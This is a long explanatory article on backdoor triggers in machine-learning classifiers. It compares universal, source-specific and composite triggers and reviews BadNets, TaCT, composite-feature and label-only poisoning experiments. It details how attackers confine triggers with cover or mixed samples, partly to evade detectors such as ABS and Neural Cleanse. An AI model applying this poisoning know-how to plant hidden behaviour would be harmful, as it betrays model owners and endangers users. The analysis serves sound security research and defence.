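# Backdoor triggers that work only on some inputs: source-specific and composite attacks, and what the restriction costs an attacker

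## What a backdoor trigger is, and what makes one universal

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. The trigger is the pattern or feature that meets this condition. The model works normally on every other input, and the owner's test data contain no triggers, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The best-known triggers work on any picture. Some researchers have deliberately built attacks whose triggers work only on pictures of certain things, or only when several ordinary features appear together, often in the hope of escaping detection.

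### The BadNets experiments

In the standard example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label, and trained an ordinary network on the originals and copies together. They had checked that this corner is dark in every original image, so no clean digit could trigger the backdoor by accident. The network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean images, and it failed to return the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of digits with the bright pixel.

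Then they did it with photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger here was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the models read between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honest model. They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

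Gu and colleagues explain why this works by imagining two networks side by side. One classifies the picture, the other detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the detector override the classifier. A real attacker cannot add a second network because the user fixes the architecture, but a single network can learn both tasks. In the digit models, the researchers found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. In the sign models, they found three groups of neurons late in the network that became active only when the sticker was present.

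The attack people now call BadNets sends any stamped image to the same class, which differs a little from most of these runs. In each single-target digit experiment, the trigger turned one particular digit into another (the experiments covered all 90 pairs), and in the sticker experiment it turned stop signs into speed-limit signs. Wang, Yao and colleagues reproduced the any-image version in *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper about a detector. They picked a target class at random, stamped a white square covering roughly 1% of the picture on a random 10% to 20% of the training images, and relabelled those images as the target. Across four tasks (digits, German traffic signs and two sets of faces), the trained models sent between 97.03% and 99.90% of stamped test images to the target class, and lost between 0.32 and 2.62 points of accuracy on clean ones.

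### The formula and the scores

Stamping a trigger on an image x is a simple operation, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, write in the following way (with Greek letters for k and d):

A(x) = (1 − k) · x + k · d

The pattern d is a picture of the trigger. The mask k sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel, from 0, which leaves the original pixel unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern. A white 4×4 square in the corner of a 32×32 image has a mask with sixteen ones and 1,008 zeros. A mask of 0.2 everywhere gives a faint overlay across the whole image, with a fifth of each pixel coming from the pattern.

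Two numbers tell an attacker whether the backdoor has worked. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the usual definitions, where f is the model, y the true label and t the target class, meaning the label that the attacker wants:

clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(A(x)) = t ]

The formula for attack success draws x from the whole test set, which makes sense only if the trigger is meant to work on every input. If there are ten equally common classes and a trigger works perfectly on one of them and never on the others, it scores 100% on the class it was built for but only about 20% on the whole test set. Half of that 20% comes from the class it works on, and the other half from images that already belonged to the target class. For a restricted trigger, the attack success rate therefore has to mean the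 share of inputs *meeting the trigger condition* that receive the attacker's output.

A restricted trigger should do nothing on inputs that carry it but don't meet its condition. The false trigger rate is the share of these inputs (or of inputs that carry only part of the trigger) that still receive the attacker's output. *Februus* (2019), a paper about a defence that cleans suspicious inputs, describes an early attempt to plant a trigger that would work on only 50 of a face recogniser's 170 labels. The trigger worked on 97.95% of the faces it was meant for, but also on up to 17.7% of faces outside the chosen 50, so the restriction was only partly effective. A universal trigger has no false trigger rate in this sense, since every input that carries it meets the condition.

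### Two properties under one word

A universal trigger is a single fixed pattern that produces the attacker's output on nearly any input that carries it, whatever the input's true class. A trigger can also work on nearly any input with a pattern that changes from one input to the next, or keep a fixed pattern that works only on some inputs.

The literature often blurs this. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) uses "universal" for attacks on images of any original class, as opposed to attacks on one source class. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, use it for triggers that look the same on every image, and then list universal, partial and dynamic backdoors as three kinds. Yet they also remark that a partial backdoor, which works only on chosen classes, uses one uniform pattern. If sameness of pattern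 were the whole test, a partial backdoor would count as universal too. It is easier to ask about inputs and patterns separately:

| Trigger | Which inputs can the attacker turn? | Does one fixed pattern do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Nearly any | Yes |
| Source-specific | Only those from chosen source classes | Yes |
| Sample-specific | Nearly any | No, each input gets its own |
| Composite | Possibly any class | No single mark is enough; two or more features or keys must appear together |

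A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes, unlike a source-agnostic one, which works whatever the input's true class. The pattern can be the same white square as before, but the training data is different. For their attack, TaCT, Tang and colleagues added cover samples, which are stamped images from other classes that keep their correct labels. Training on these samples encourages the model to take the rest of the image into account when the square is present.

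A sample-specific trigger varies from image to image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines it by the requirement that any two different images carry different triggers. An encoder, which is a separate neural network, creates each trigger by hiding a short string of text in the image as faint noise. The string stays the same (it might be the name of the target class), but the noise depends on the image, so the method of making the trigger is fixed while the pattern varies. The attack is still meant to work on images of any class, since the prediction should flip "no matter what its ground-truth label is". However, the attacker must run the encoder on each image before it reaches the model, which seems impractical for an attack that relies on a printed sticker and someone else's camera.

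Composite triggers are harder to classify because they restrict what the trigger can be, but not necessarily whom it works on. Suppose a face recogniser identifies the person in a photograph as the chief executive whenever sunglasses and a red scarf both appear. Anyone can put on both, so the trigger may well work on every person in the database. However, the attacker can no longer rely on a single arbitrary mark, and neither the sunglasses nor the scarf may activate the backdoor alone. Ordinary features also turn up by chance in genuine photographs, whereas a bright mark in the corner of a digit image stands out because that corner is dark in every genuine digit.

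*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) uses "universal" in a different sense, to mean that a backdoor can reach every *target* class. The attacker can therefore wait until the attack to choose which wrong label to produce. The paper gives each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet-1K dataset its own trigger, a grid of black and white squares that encodes a 30-digit binary number. Classes that look alike to a neural network get similar codes, so learning one trigger helps the model learn others. With 2,000 poisoned images, 0.16% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 80.1% of the time on average across all target classes. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "universal" in the same sense and reports success of up to 91.3% at the same poisoning rate, with near-invisible noise in place of the grids. Each pattern in these attacks is meant to work on any input,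 so the attacker has roughly a thousand triggers that are universal in the ordinary sense.

### Who plants the backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists six points where an attacker can plant a backdoor, from the software libraries that people use for training to the model after deployment. Two of these matter most for the choice of trigger.

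One kind of attacker can only poison data. Tang and colleagues assume that this attacker fully controls some of the sources of the training data but never touches the training process or the finished model. This has often been enough to plant a backdoor, and they cite an earlier attack that did so with as few as 115 poisoned images.

The other attacker supplies the finished model. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network design to an outside company, gets trained weights back, and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on private data. The supplier can do anything except change the design, and can even edit the weights by hand. A related victim downloads a ready-made model and retrains part of it for a new task. Gu and colleagues tested this case by retraining a backdoored model for American traffic signs on Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived, with accuracy of 74.9%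 on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. When they multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. A careful user might notice the drop on clean signs.

The same kind of trigger can be easy for a model supplier to plant but impossible for someone who can only poison the training data. Li and colleagues see it as a serious practical weakness that a rival sample-specific attack requires control of the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), while their own requires only poisoned images. Restricted triggers raise a similar problem. A supplier can add as many cover samples as needed, measure the false trigger rate, and retrain the model if the rate is too high. Someone who slips images into a public dataset has to include the cover samples among the few images they can add,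 and may get only one try.

### Partial backdoors

Gu and colleagues' formal definition of a backdoor does not require the trigger to work on every input. It uses a function that returns 1 for inputs with some secret property and 0 for all others, and that property could be either "a yellow sticker" or "a stop sign with a yellow sticker". Their stop-sign result doesn't show which of the two the model learned, because they reported the attack's success only on stop signs with stickers.

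Wang and colleagues define a backdoor more narrowly, as one that sends arbitrary inputs to a single target label. Their detector depends on this definition because it searches for a small patch that moves images of every other class into the same label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) objects that this definition makes a backdoor the same as an adversarial patch, a sticker that can also fool a network nobody has tampered with. It also objects that the search, by design, misses triggers that are part of the scene.

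In the same paper that introduced the best-known detector of unrestricted triggers, Wang and colleagues wrote that an attacker might deliberately limit a trigger to certain classes, possibly to avoid detection. They called the result a "partial" backdoor, though later papers call it source-specific, source-label-specific or class-specific. They planted one in a digit classifier, for a single pair of digits, and found that it worked very well.

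They also called partial backdoors "less powerful". This is true by definition if power means the number of inputs an attacker can make the model misclassify, but it may not matter to the attacker. Someone who wants cars to run stop signs loses nothing if the sticker has no effect on warning signs, whereas someone who wants a symbol that gets any stranger past a face scanner loses nearly the whole attack if it works only for some people. The restriction may also require more poisoned data or make the trigger fail more often on the inputs where it should work.

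## Attack experiments that limit a trigger to chosen classes

Tang and colleagues measured both of these drawbacks in their 2019 TaCT experiments. They first tested how widely an unrestricted trigger would work. If a trigger planted with images of one class already worked only on that class, restricting it would have neither drawback.

### How far a trigger spreads by default

Tang and colleagues used GTSRB, a dataset of about 39,000 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They took 200 images of one kind of sign, pasted a small box onto each, labelled them all as class 0, and added them to the training data, making up 0.5% of it. The data therefore contained no examples of the box on any other kind of sign.

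The trigger spread anyway. The network assigned class 0 to 99.6% of stamped images from the source class, but also to 54.6% of stamped images from all classes taken together. (The second figure includes the source class, so the rate on the other classes was a little lower.)

Taking the attack images from more classes widened the effect much more than adding images from the same class. With 2,000 attack images from one class, the network classified 67.1% of all stamped signs as class 0, compared with 95.8% when the 2,000 images came from ten classes, which is close to a universal trigger. Tang and colleagues also pasted the box onto random images that belonged to no class, and the network classified at least 98.7% of these as class 0, even when the attack images came from a single source class. So the box alone was enough when the rest of the image didn't suggest another label. Presumably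 it failed on some signs because their own features outweighed it.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) got a very similar result in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They put a small patch on 50 images from one class, or 0.1% of the data, and relabelled them. The trigger worked on 92.2% of the source class and had a false trigger rate of 54.3% on the classes that were neither source nor target.

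Not every trigger spreads like this. In the same experiments, a slight warping of the image had a false trigger rate of 3.6% and a coarser set of colours had one of 2.5%, although Yang and colleagues added no cover samples for either. Both triggers still worked on more than 90% of the source class. A faint chessboard pattern had a false trigger rate of 58.4% even though it alters the whole picture, as the other two do, so covering the whole picture does not by itself keep a trigger confined to the source class.

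*DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper about a detector, found that models trained on sample-specific triggers also learned, as a by-product, fixed triggers that worked on any image.

### How TaCT confines the trigger

Tang and colleagues give the example of a crooked system administrator who wants a face recogniser to identify him as the company's CEO. If he poisons the training data only with pictures of himself wearing the trigger, many colleagues who happen to wear the same thing may become the CEO as well, and somebody will probably notice. With TaCT, the training data has three parts:

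1. ordinary photographs of everyone, with the correct names;
2. attack images, which show the administrator with the trigger and carry the CEO's name;
3. cover samples, which show other employees with the trigger and carry their own names.

There are two simple rules that a network could learn from the attack images, and both fail somewhere else in the data. "Anyone with the trigger is the CEO" gives the wrong answer on the cover samples. "The administrator is the CEO" gives the wrong answer on ordinary photographs of the administrator. The network can fit all three parts only by combining the two conditions. With A(x), t and y as before, the attacker wants:

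f(A(x)) = t if x comes from the source class

f(A(x)) = y if x comes from any other class

To find out how many cover samples this takes, Tang and colleagues went back to the traffic signs. They kept the attack images at 2% of the training data, all from one class, and raised the share of cover samples in ten steps from 0.1% to 1%. Five of the steps show the pattern:

| Cover samples, as a share of training data | Attack success rate on the source class | False trigger rate | Clean accuracy |
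|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 96.9% | 8.5% | 96.0% |
| 0.4% | 98.0% | 6.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.6% | 97.0% | 4.8% | 96.6% |
| 1.0% | 98.0% | 4.7% | 96.5% |

The first row shows the largest drop. In the earlier experiment, with no cover samples, attack images from one class at 1.5% and 2.5% of the data changed the classification of 59.9% and 63.2% of all stamped signs. Adding 0.1% of cover samples, about 40 pictures, cut that rate by roughly four fifths. The next 200 or so brought it down to 4.8%, and the last 160 barely changed it.

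Cover samples lowered the attack success rate by only about two points, to between 96.3% and 98.0% across all ten steps. Clean accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.9%, compared with 96.4% for a model with no backdoor.

Tang and colleagues describe the remaining 4.7% of images only as "misclassified", which could mean that the network gave them the target label or any wrong label. If it means any wrong label, most of the 4.7% is ordinary error, because the same networks misclassify about 3.5% of signs with no box on them. The figure is also an average, so if the classes were equally common, every image in two of the 42 other classes could be misclassified and the average would still be just under 5%. This matters for the administrator, who needs the trigger to do nothing on the particular colleagues who might wear it.

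An attacker probably doesn't need cover samples from every class. To test detectors, Tang and colleagues built TaCT models using 800 attack images and 400 cover samples, with the cover samples taken from only two classes. If the models in the table also used cover samples from so few classes, the restriction must have extended to dozens of classes that never appeared with the box in training.

TaCT can also work when attack images make up far less than 2% of the data. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) compares TaCT with an attack whose cover samples come from all classes. It reports a success rate for TaCT of 93.9% with 50 attack images and 96.9% with 100, using as many cover samples as attack images. For an attacker who can only poison data, the main added difficulty is therefore getting the cover samples into the training set. The administrator,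 for example, has to add pictures of his colleagues wearing the trigger. These pictures are correctly labeled, so a person checking labels would have no reason to remove them.

Tang and colleagues repeated the attack with four triggers on four datasets, including the thousand-class ImageNet and the face-recognition dataset MegaFace, which is closest to the CEO example. They used 2% attack images and 1% cover samples on the signs, ImageNet and the faces. Three of the triggers had success rates between 93.4% and 99.3% on all four datasets, and the fourth had rates between 81.4% and 84.6%. Clean accuracy fell by at most half a point except on CIFAR-10, where one trigger lowered it by 3.7 points. However, Tang and colleagues report only success on the source class for these runs, not the false trigger rate, so the good results on confining the trigger come from the traffic signs alone.

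In these experiments, software pasted every trigger into the images, normally at the same position. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, TaCT's success rate fell from 98% with a fixed trigger position to 76% when the position varied. A sticker on a real sign moves within the frame as the car approaches, so an attacker outside the laboratory might get a success rate closer to 76%. The attacker must also choose the source class before training. If the administrator later wants an accomplice to pass as the CEO too, he has to poison the data again and wait for the company to retrain.

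### What happens to the latent representations

An image classifier turns a picture into a latent representation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its last layer computes the label from that vector. Tang and colleagues wanted to know whether attack images and genuine images of the target class, which get the same label, also get similar vectors. They plotted the vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and kept the first two directions.

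In one plot of a network with an ordinary backdoor and two source classes, signs from the two classes partly merged when stamped with the trigger box, but stayed apart from genuine signs of the target class. This fits Gu and colleagues' idea of a trigger detector that overrides the classifier, since the underlying sign mattered much less once the box was present.

Tang and colleagues then compared a network trained without cover samples with one trained on TaCT data. Attack images and genuine target images formed separate groups in the first network's representations but mixed together in the second's. Their explanation is that the second network cannot classify by the box alone, so its representation of an attack image has to keep information about the sign.

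This explains why the trigger loses its dominance, but it doesn't fully explain why attack images end up among images of the target class. An image that keeps the features of its source class could just as well be represented somewhere between the two classes. The amount of mixing also depended on the trigger, and was greatest for a small trigger at the centre of the image.

The plots are also weaker evidence than they look. Two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be easy to separate in the several hundred dimensions it omits. Tang and colleagues' own detector, SCAn, separated the groups by comparing statistics across all classes.

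### Repeating the experiment on other models

Yang and colleagues come closest to replicating TaCT. They present their "mixed label attack" as new, but it uses the same method. The main difference is that the cover samples come from every class except the source and target. Like Tang and colleagues, they assume the attacker can only poison data.

Yang and colleagues ran each attack with and without cover samples, using four triggers (a small patch, a faint chessboard, a change to one or a few pixels, and a half-transparent patch), and averaged over ten models each time. There was one source class on CIFAR-10 and there were seven on the other two datasets. The ranges below cover the four triggers:

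| Dataset and network | Attack success rate, without → with cover samples | False trigger rate, without → with cover samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5–93.0% → 91.7–94.0% | 36.4–58.4% → 4.3–24.6% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 93.8–100% → 95.8–99.1% | 10.9–98.8% → 1.0–6.5% |
| 40 classes of TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 90.5–98.6% → 84.7–86.1% | 82.8–91.2% → 20.1–34.1% |

On traffic signs, the result matches the one from 2019. Adding cover samples cut the patch's false trigger rate from 98.8% to 6.5% and lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point. Clean accuracy for that trigger fell from 95.6% to 93.1%, a larger drop than in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

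Confinement worked less well on CIFAR-10 for two of the triggers, whose false trigger rates stayed above 24%, probably because they had very few cover samples. Yang and colleagues used the smallest amount of poison that still gave a success rate of around 90%, with equal numbers of attack images and cover samples. The patch therefore had only 50 cover samples spread over eight classes, or about six per class. The single-pixel trigger needed 1,500 attack images, so it had 1,500 cover samples, and its false trigger rate was 4.3%. The triggers differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the number of cover samples made the difference, but Tang and colleagues' table shows the same trend with a single trigger.

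Results were worst for the attacker on TinyImageNet, where the restriction lowered the success rate by 4.5 to 13.4 points and at least a fifth of stamped images from the wrong classes were still classified as the target. A shortage of cover samples can't be the whole explanation, because the half-transparent patch had about 2,800 and still had a false trigger rate of 20.1%. These networks classified only about 65% of clean images correctly. A backdoor that depends on an image's class can hardly be more precise than the network is at recognising that class, so source-specific triggers may work better in more accurate models.

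Cover samples have become a standard part of other researchers' attacks. *CASSOCK* (2022) makes the trigger more transparent in the attack images than in the cover samples. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the use of cover samples "laundry" and combines it with two other techniques on networks up to ResNet101. The first shows the network only part of the trigger during training and uses the whole trigger in the attack. The second gives one trigger several target classes, so the source class determines which wrong label the network outputs, not just whether the backdoor activates.

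*T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) uses the three-part training set to attack spiking neural networks, which process streams of brief signals from a special camera. Its triggers change only the timing of the signals, for instance by delaying the stream, and add nothing to the picture. The paper calls the restricted version "sample-specific", although the restriction is on classes. The success rates of nearly 100% in its summary are for the single-target and multi-target attacks, not for this version.

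These replications are more recent than TaCT but do not use larger networks. Tang and colleagues used ResNet101 for faces in 2019, and the false trigger rates in the table above come from smaller networks. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, includes a vision transformer, an image model with the kind of architecture used in language models. However, TaCT is not among the five attacks in its results.

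In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) send one source class to one target class in a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 by editing the weights, without poisoning any data. They add an extra layer just before the output and train the network normally. Then they fit a simple classifier that separates the layer's activations for the source class from those for the target class, which gives them a direction from one class to the other. They amplify the layer's weights along this direction and merge the layer into the output layer, so the finished network has its original architecture. Finally, they compute a pattern that, when added to an image, pushes its activations along the same direction.

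Eggen and colleagues report consistently high success rates and almost no loss of clean accuracy. Only someone who supplies the model can carry out their attack, but it doesn't need the cover samples that someone poisoning data would need. In TaCT, those samples teach the network to ignore the trigger on other classes, and nothing in the weight edit does this. As with the stickered stop signs in *BadNets*, a high success rate on the source class therefore doesn't show that the trigger is source-specific.

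## Attack experiments that build a trigger from ordinary features

A source-specific trigger is still a foreign mark, such as a box or a sticker, that works only on some inputs. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, instead made the trigger a combination of things the model already has to recognise. In their main example, a face recogniser labels a picture as person C when persons A and B appear in it together, but still recognises A, B and C when each appears alone.

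They assume that the attacker supplies the model, whether newly trained or retrained, and has the whole training set.

### Three kinds of training data

To plant this backdoor, the attacker needs pictures of A and B together, and an ordinary face dataset may have none. Lin and colleagues therefore use a program they call a mixer. For faces, it cuts the face out of one photograph and pastes it into the background of another. For very small pictures, where the object fills the frame, it joins half of one picture to half of another. For news text, it splits two items at their punctuation marks and joins part of one to part of the other. The training set then has three parts:

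1. normal samples, which are original items with their correct labels;
2. poisonous samples, which join an item of class A to an item of class B and carry the label C;
3. mixed samples, which join two items of the same class and keep that class's label.

Mixed samples are a kind of cover sample, which the attacker adds because the mixer leaves a sharp edge where it pastes two photographs together. If only the poisonous samples had this edge, the network could learn to associate it with C and ignore the people. A mixed sample has the same edge but combines two photographs of the same person, such as A, and keeps that person's label. The attacker makes these samples for every class, so the edge no longer predicts the label.

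However, no training sample shows A beside anyone other than B, so the network never learns directly that A with a stranger should not be labeled C. Lin and colleagues give no false trigger rate for such pairs. Their clean test sets show that A alone doesn't activate the backdoor, but leave open whether A with someone other than B would.

The attacker also makes new poisonous and mixed samples for every pass through the data, and adds a term to the training loss that pulls representations of the same class together and pushes A, B and C apart. Both steps require control over training, which someone who can only poison data doesn't have.

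### The region between two classes

An image classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Lin and colleagues noticed that when a picture contains features of two classes, both classes get high scores. A clean model is therefore already sensitive to the combination, and the attacker only has to change which class the model outputs when both scores are high.

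They illustrate this with a two-dimensional diagram that has pictures of A on one side and pictures of B on the other. A clean network's decision boundary runs through the nearly empty region between them. The backdoored network classifies a strip of this region as C. Ordinary pictures rarely fall in that strip, so clean accuracy hardly changes.

Lin and colleagues call the resulting condition "XOR-like". XOR (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of two things is true. The model's ordinary answers fit this description, since it outputs A if only A is present and B if only B is present. The condition for C is simpler because both must be present (a logical AND).

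The trigger can combine more than two people. The attack's success rate on faces was 86.3% with two people, 85.0% with three and 83.6% with four. Each extra person made the condition stricter and lowered the success rate by 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

### The pair alone, and the pair beside a third subject

Lin and colleagues test the backdoor in two modes. In the "trigger only" mode, the input shows A and B and nothing else of interest, and the model should output C. This attack is far from universal, because the attacker can't change the label of anyone who isn't part of the trigger. It would suit two accomplices who want the system to output a third person's identity, but not a stranger who wants to get in alone.

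In "trigger plus other", the input is a picture of another person, K, with A and B in the background, and the model should output C instead of K. If this works for every K, the composite trigger works on nearly all inputs, like a universal trigger. Unlike a universal trigger, it has no fixed pattern, since any photographs of A and B will do.

Lin and colleagues deliberately left third people out of the poisonous samples to avoid confusing the network, so any success in this mode comes from the backdoor generalizing to images it wasn't trained on. On 500 test images of faces, the attack succeeded 81.7% of the time, less than five percentage points below the trigger-only rate. The researchers attribute the drop to K's own features, which compete with the pair's.

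The news-topic experiment reached 84.1% in this mode, but that result is weak evidence about universality because the dataset has only four topics: world, sports, business, and one that covers technology. With world and sports as the trigger and business as the target, only the technology topic is left to attack.

### Results on seven tasks

The experiments cover four classification tasks and three object-detection tasks. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. Researchers score it by mean average precision (mAP), a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the detector finds more of the right objects and makes fewer false detections.

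| Task | Clean score, without → with backdoor | Trigger only | Trigger plus other | Poisonous share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 82.7% → 82.4% | 80.8% | not tested | 9% |
| German traffic signs | 94.5% → 94.0% | 85.6% | not tested | 2.3% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 99.7% → 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% | 0.08% |
| News topics | 89.7% → 88.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% | 9% |
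| Detection, COCO | 0.568 → 0.567 mAP | 0.72 mAP | not applicable | 0.7% |
| Detection, VOC | 0.737 → 0.734 mAP | 0.68 mAP | not applicable | 1.1% |
| Detection, ILSVRC | 0.646 → 0.632 mAP | 0.54 mAP | not applicable | 0.2% |

The second mode doesn't apply to detectors because they label each object separately, so a pair in one part of the picture doesn't change the labels of other objects. Lin and colleagues summarise the trigger-only results as an average success of 76.5%, but this average wrongly treats mAP scores as percentages of successful attacks. Comparing the detection scores with the clean ones is more useful. On COCO the detector found the attacker's false objects at least as well as it found real ones, and on the other two datasets it was somewhat worse at finding the false ones.

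For small photographs, signs and faces, the number of poisonous samples matches the average size of a class, so their share of the data falls as the number of classes rises. For faces, that is 467 samples, or 0.08%. This share understates how much data the attacker changed, because in all four classification tasks the attacker also replaced half of the normal data with mixed samples, nearly 300,000 for faces. By comparison, the cover samples in TaCT made up 1% of the data or less.

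All the face tests above used pictures made by the mixer, so Lin and colleagues also composed some by hand in Photoshop. The attack worked on 8 of 9 pictures that showed the pair alone and on 7 of 9 that also showed a third person. These counts agree with the larger tests, but with only nine pictures, 8 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%.

The detection attacks need no mixer, because photographs with several objects often contain the combination already. In the best-known example, the detector reports a traffic light when a person holds an umbrella overhead. The attacker writes this down as a rule about the two boxes:

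- the centre of the umbrella is above the top of the person's box;
- the umbrella's left and right edges lie on either side of the person's centre;
- the two boxes overlap by at least a small amount;
- the person's box has between 0.6 and 2.4 times the area of the umbrella's.

The attacker then searches the dataset for pictures that satisfy the rule and relabels them. This attack scored 0.77 mAP, and it also worked on a few photographs that Lin and colleagues took themselves. Other combinations scored lower, down to 0.52 for an attack meant to make the model identify a keyboard and mouse as a toaster.

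### The measured price of the mixed samples

Lin and colleagues' attack on the small photographs aims to make the network label an airplane joined to a car as a bird. They retrained the network with parts of the training data missing, then ran ABS, a detector that looks for neurons able to force a particular label and builds a candidate trigger from them. ABS scores the candidate trigger by the share of ordinary images it pushes into one class, with separate scores for a patch and for a filter over the whole image.

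| Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | ABS score, patch | ABS score, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal samples only (no backdoor) | 82.7% | – | 0.24 | 0 |
| Normal, mixed and poisonous | 82.4% | 80.8% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Normal and poisonous | 81.2% | 98.4% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mixed and poisonous | 78.7% | 79.9% | 0 | 1.0 |

Without mixed samples, the attack almost always worked, but ABS found a trigger that worked on every image it tried. This trigger was a straight vertical line, the edge where the mixer had joined the two halves. With mixed samples, ABS scored the backdoored network slightly lower than the clean one, but the attack's success rate fell by 17.6 points.

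These two success rates measure different backdoors, though. The test images came from the same mixer, so they had the edge too. A network that has learned the edge will pass this test easily, and would probably also classify a frog joined to a horse as a bird. It might miss a real photograph of an airplane behind a car, which has no edge. The 98.4% is therefore closer to the success rate of a universal trigger that the attacker planted by accident, while the 80.8% measures the intended composite trigger. If so, giving up a universal trigger lowered the success rate on this task by roughly 17.6 points, much more than the two points TaCT lost by using cover samples on traffic signs.

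Some of the loss may occur because the network recognises only about 83% of whole, clean pictures, and here it has to recognise halves. That can't be the full explanation, because the composite trigger also failed on about one picture in seven with the face recogniser, which was right on 99.7% of clean faces.

The attack's success also depends on how much of the network the attacker can retrain. When the attacker started from a trained clean network, retraining only the last layer gave a success rate of 22.5%, retraining the last three layers gave 62.8%, and retraining the last five gave 77.0%. A trigger that combines two classes seems to be hard to plant in the final layer alone.

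All of these results come from one small dataset, CIFAR-10, because the version of ABS available at the time ran only on it, and each row of the table describes a single network. In 2022, Ma and colleagues' detector, Beatrix, caught the attack. They ran Lin and colleagues' own code on the same task, and Beatrix correctly identified the bird class.

### When the features occur by chance

A trigger built from ordinary features, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead, can easily appear when no attacker is present, which is unlikely for a yellow square on a stop sign. The backdoor then activates by accident. This differs from a false trigger, where the backdoor activates on an input that doesn't meet its condition. Better training can lower the false trigger rate but not the accident rate, which depends only on how often the combination of features occurs.

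*Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest labelling company that can change labels but not images. The models under attack list everything in a picture, and the trigger is a combination of categories, such as a person, a car and a traffic light together. The company finds every training image with all three and deletes "traffic light" from its labels. Models trained on these labels missed the traffic light in 89.1% or 96.1% of such pictures, depending on the architecture.

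Since this attacker can't add images, the combination must already be common in the training data. Chen and colleagues chose one combination that occurs in 1.5% of COCO's training images and another, a person with a car, that occurs in 5% of a smaller dataset. If the model's later inputs resemble its training data, the backdoor will activate on about one ordinary picture in 67 for the first combination and one in 20 for the second.

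Longer combinations are rarer, but they also worked less well when Chen and colleagues compared sets of two to six categories with the same number of poisoned images. The researchers attribute this to pictures that contain only some of the trigger's categories. These pictures keep their correct labels, so training on them moves the model back towards the right answer, much as cover samples do.

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, found a similar lower limit for the umbrella. They also changed only labels, and made two object detectors label the person as a stop sign or fail to detect them. Of COCO's 118,287 training images, 1,779 met their rule for a person under an umbrella, again 1.5%. When they poisoned fewer of these images, the success rate levelled off only once the poisoned images exceeded 0.9% of the dataset. They tested this on only one video and one of the detectors.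 They conclude that an attacker whose combination is rarer than this has to choose another one.

An attacker who can only change labels thus can't have a trigger that is both reliable and rare, but a model supplier with a mixer can, because the mixer can combine images of two people who have never met. If two unrelated features each appear in 1% of inputs, they appear together in only 0.01%. Related features, such as umbrellas and people, appear together far more often. Lin and colleagues' trigger for news text is risky because any bulletin that moves from world events to football results contains it.

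A common trigger will also appear in the owner's test data. COCO's validation set has 5,000 images, and if people under umbrellas are as common there as in the training set, about 75 of the images show one. An owner would not notice the attack from the average score, which fell by at most 0.9 points in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. But an owner who checked the errors one by one might notice that many involve umbrellas.

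In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched public image collections for single objects that often appear beside many others and could serve as triggers after relabelling, such as jeans or a chair. They rejected hands, eyes and people because these might get into a picture by accident, but they kept jeans.

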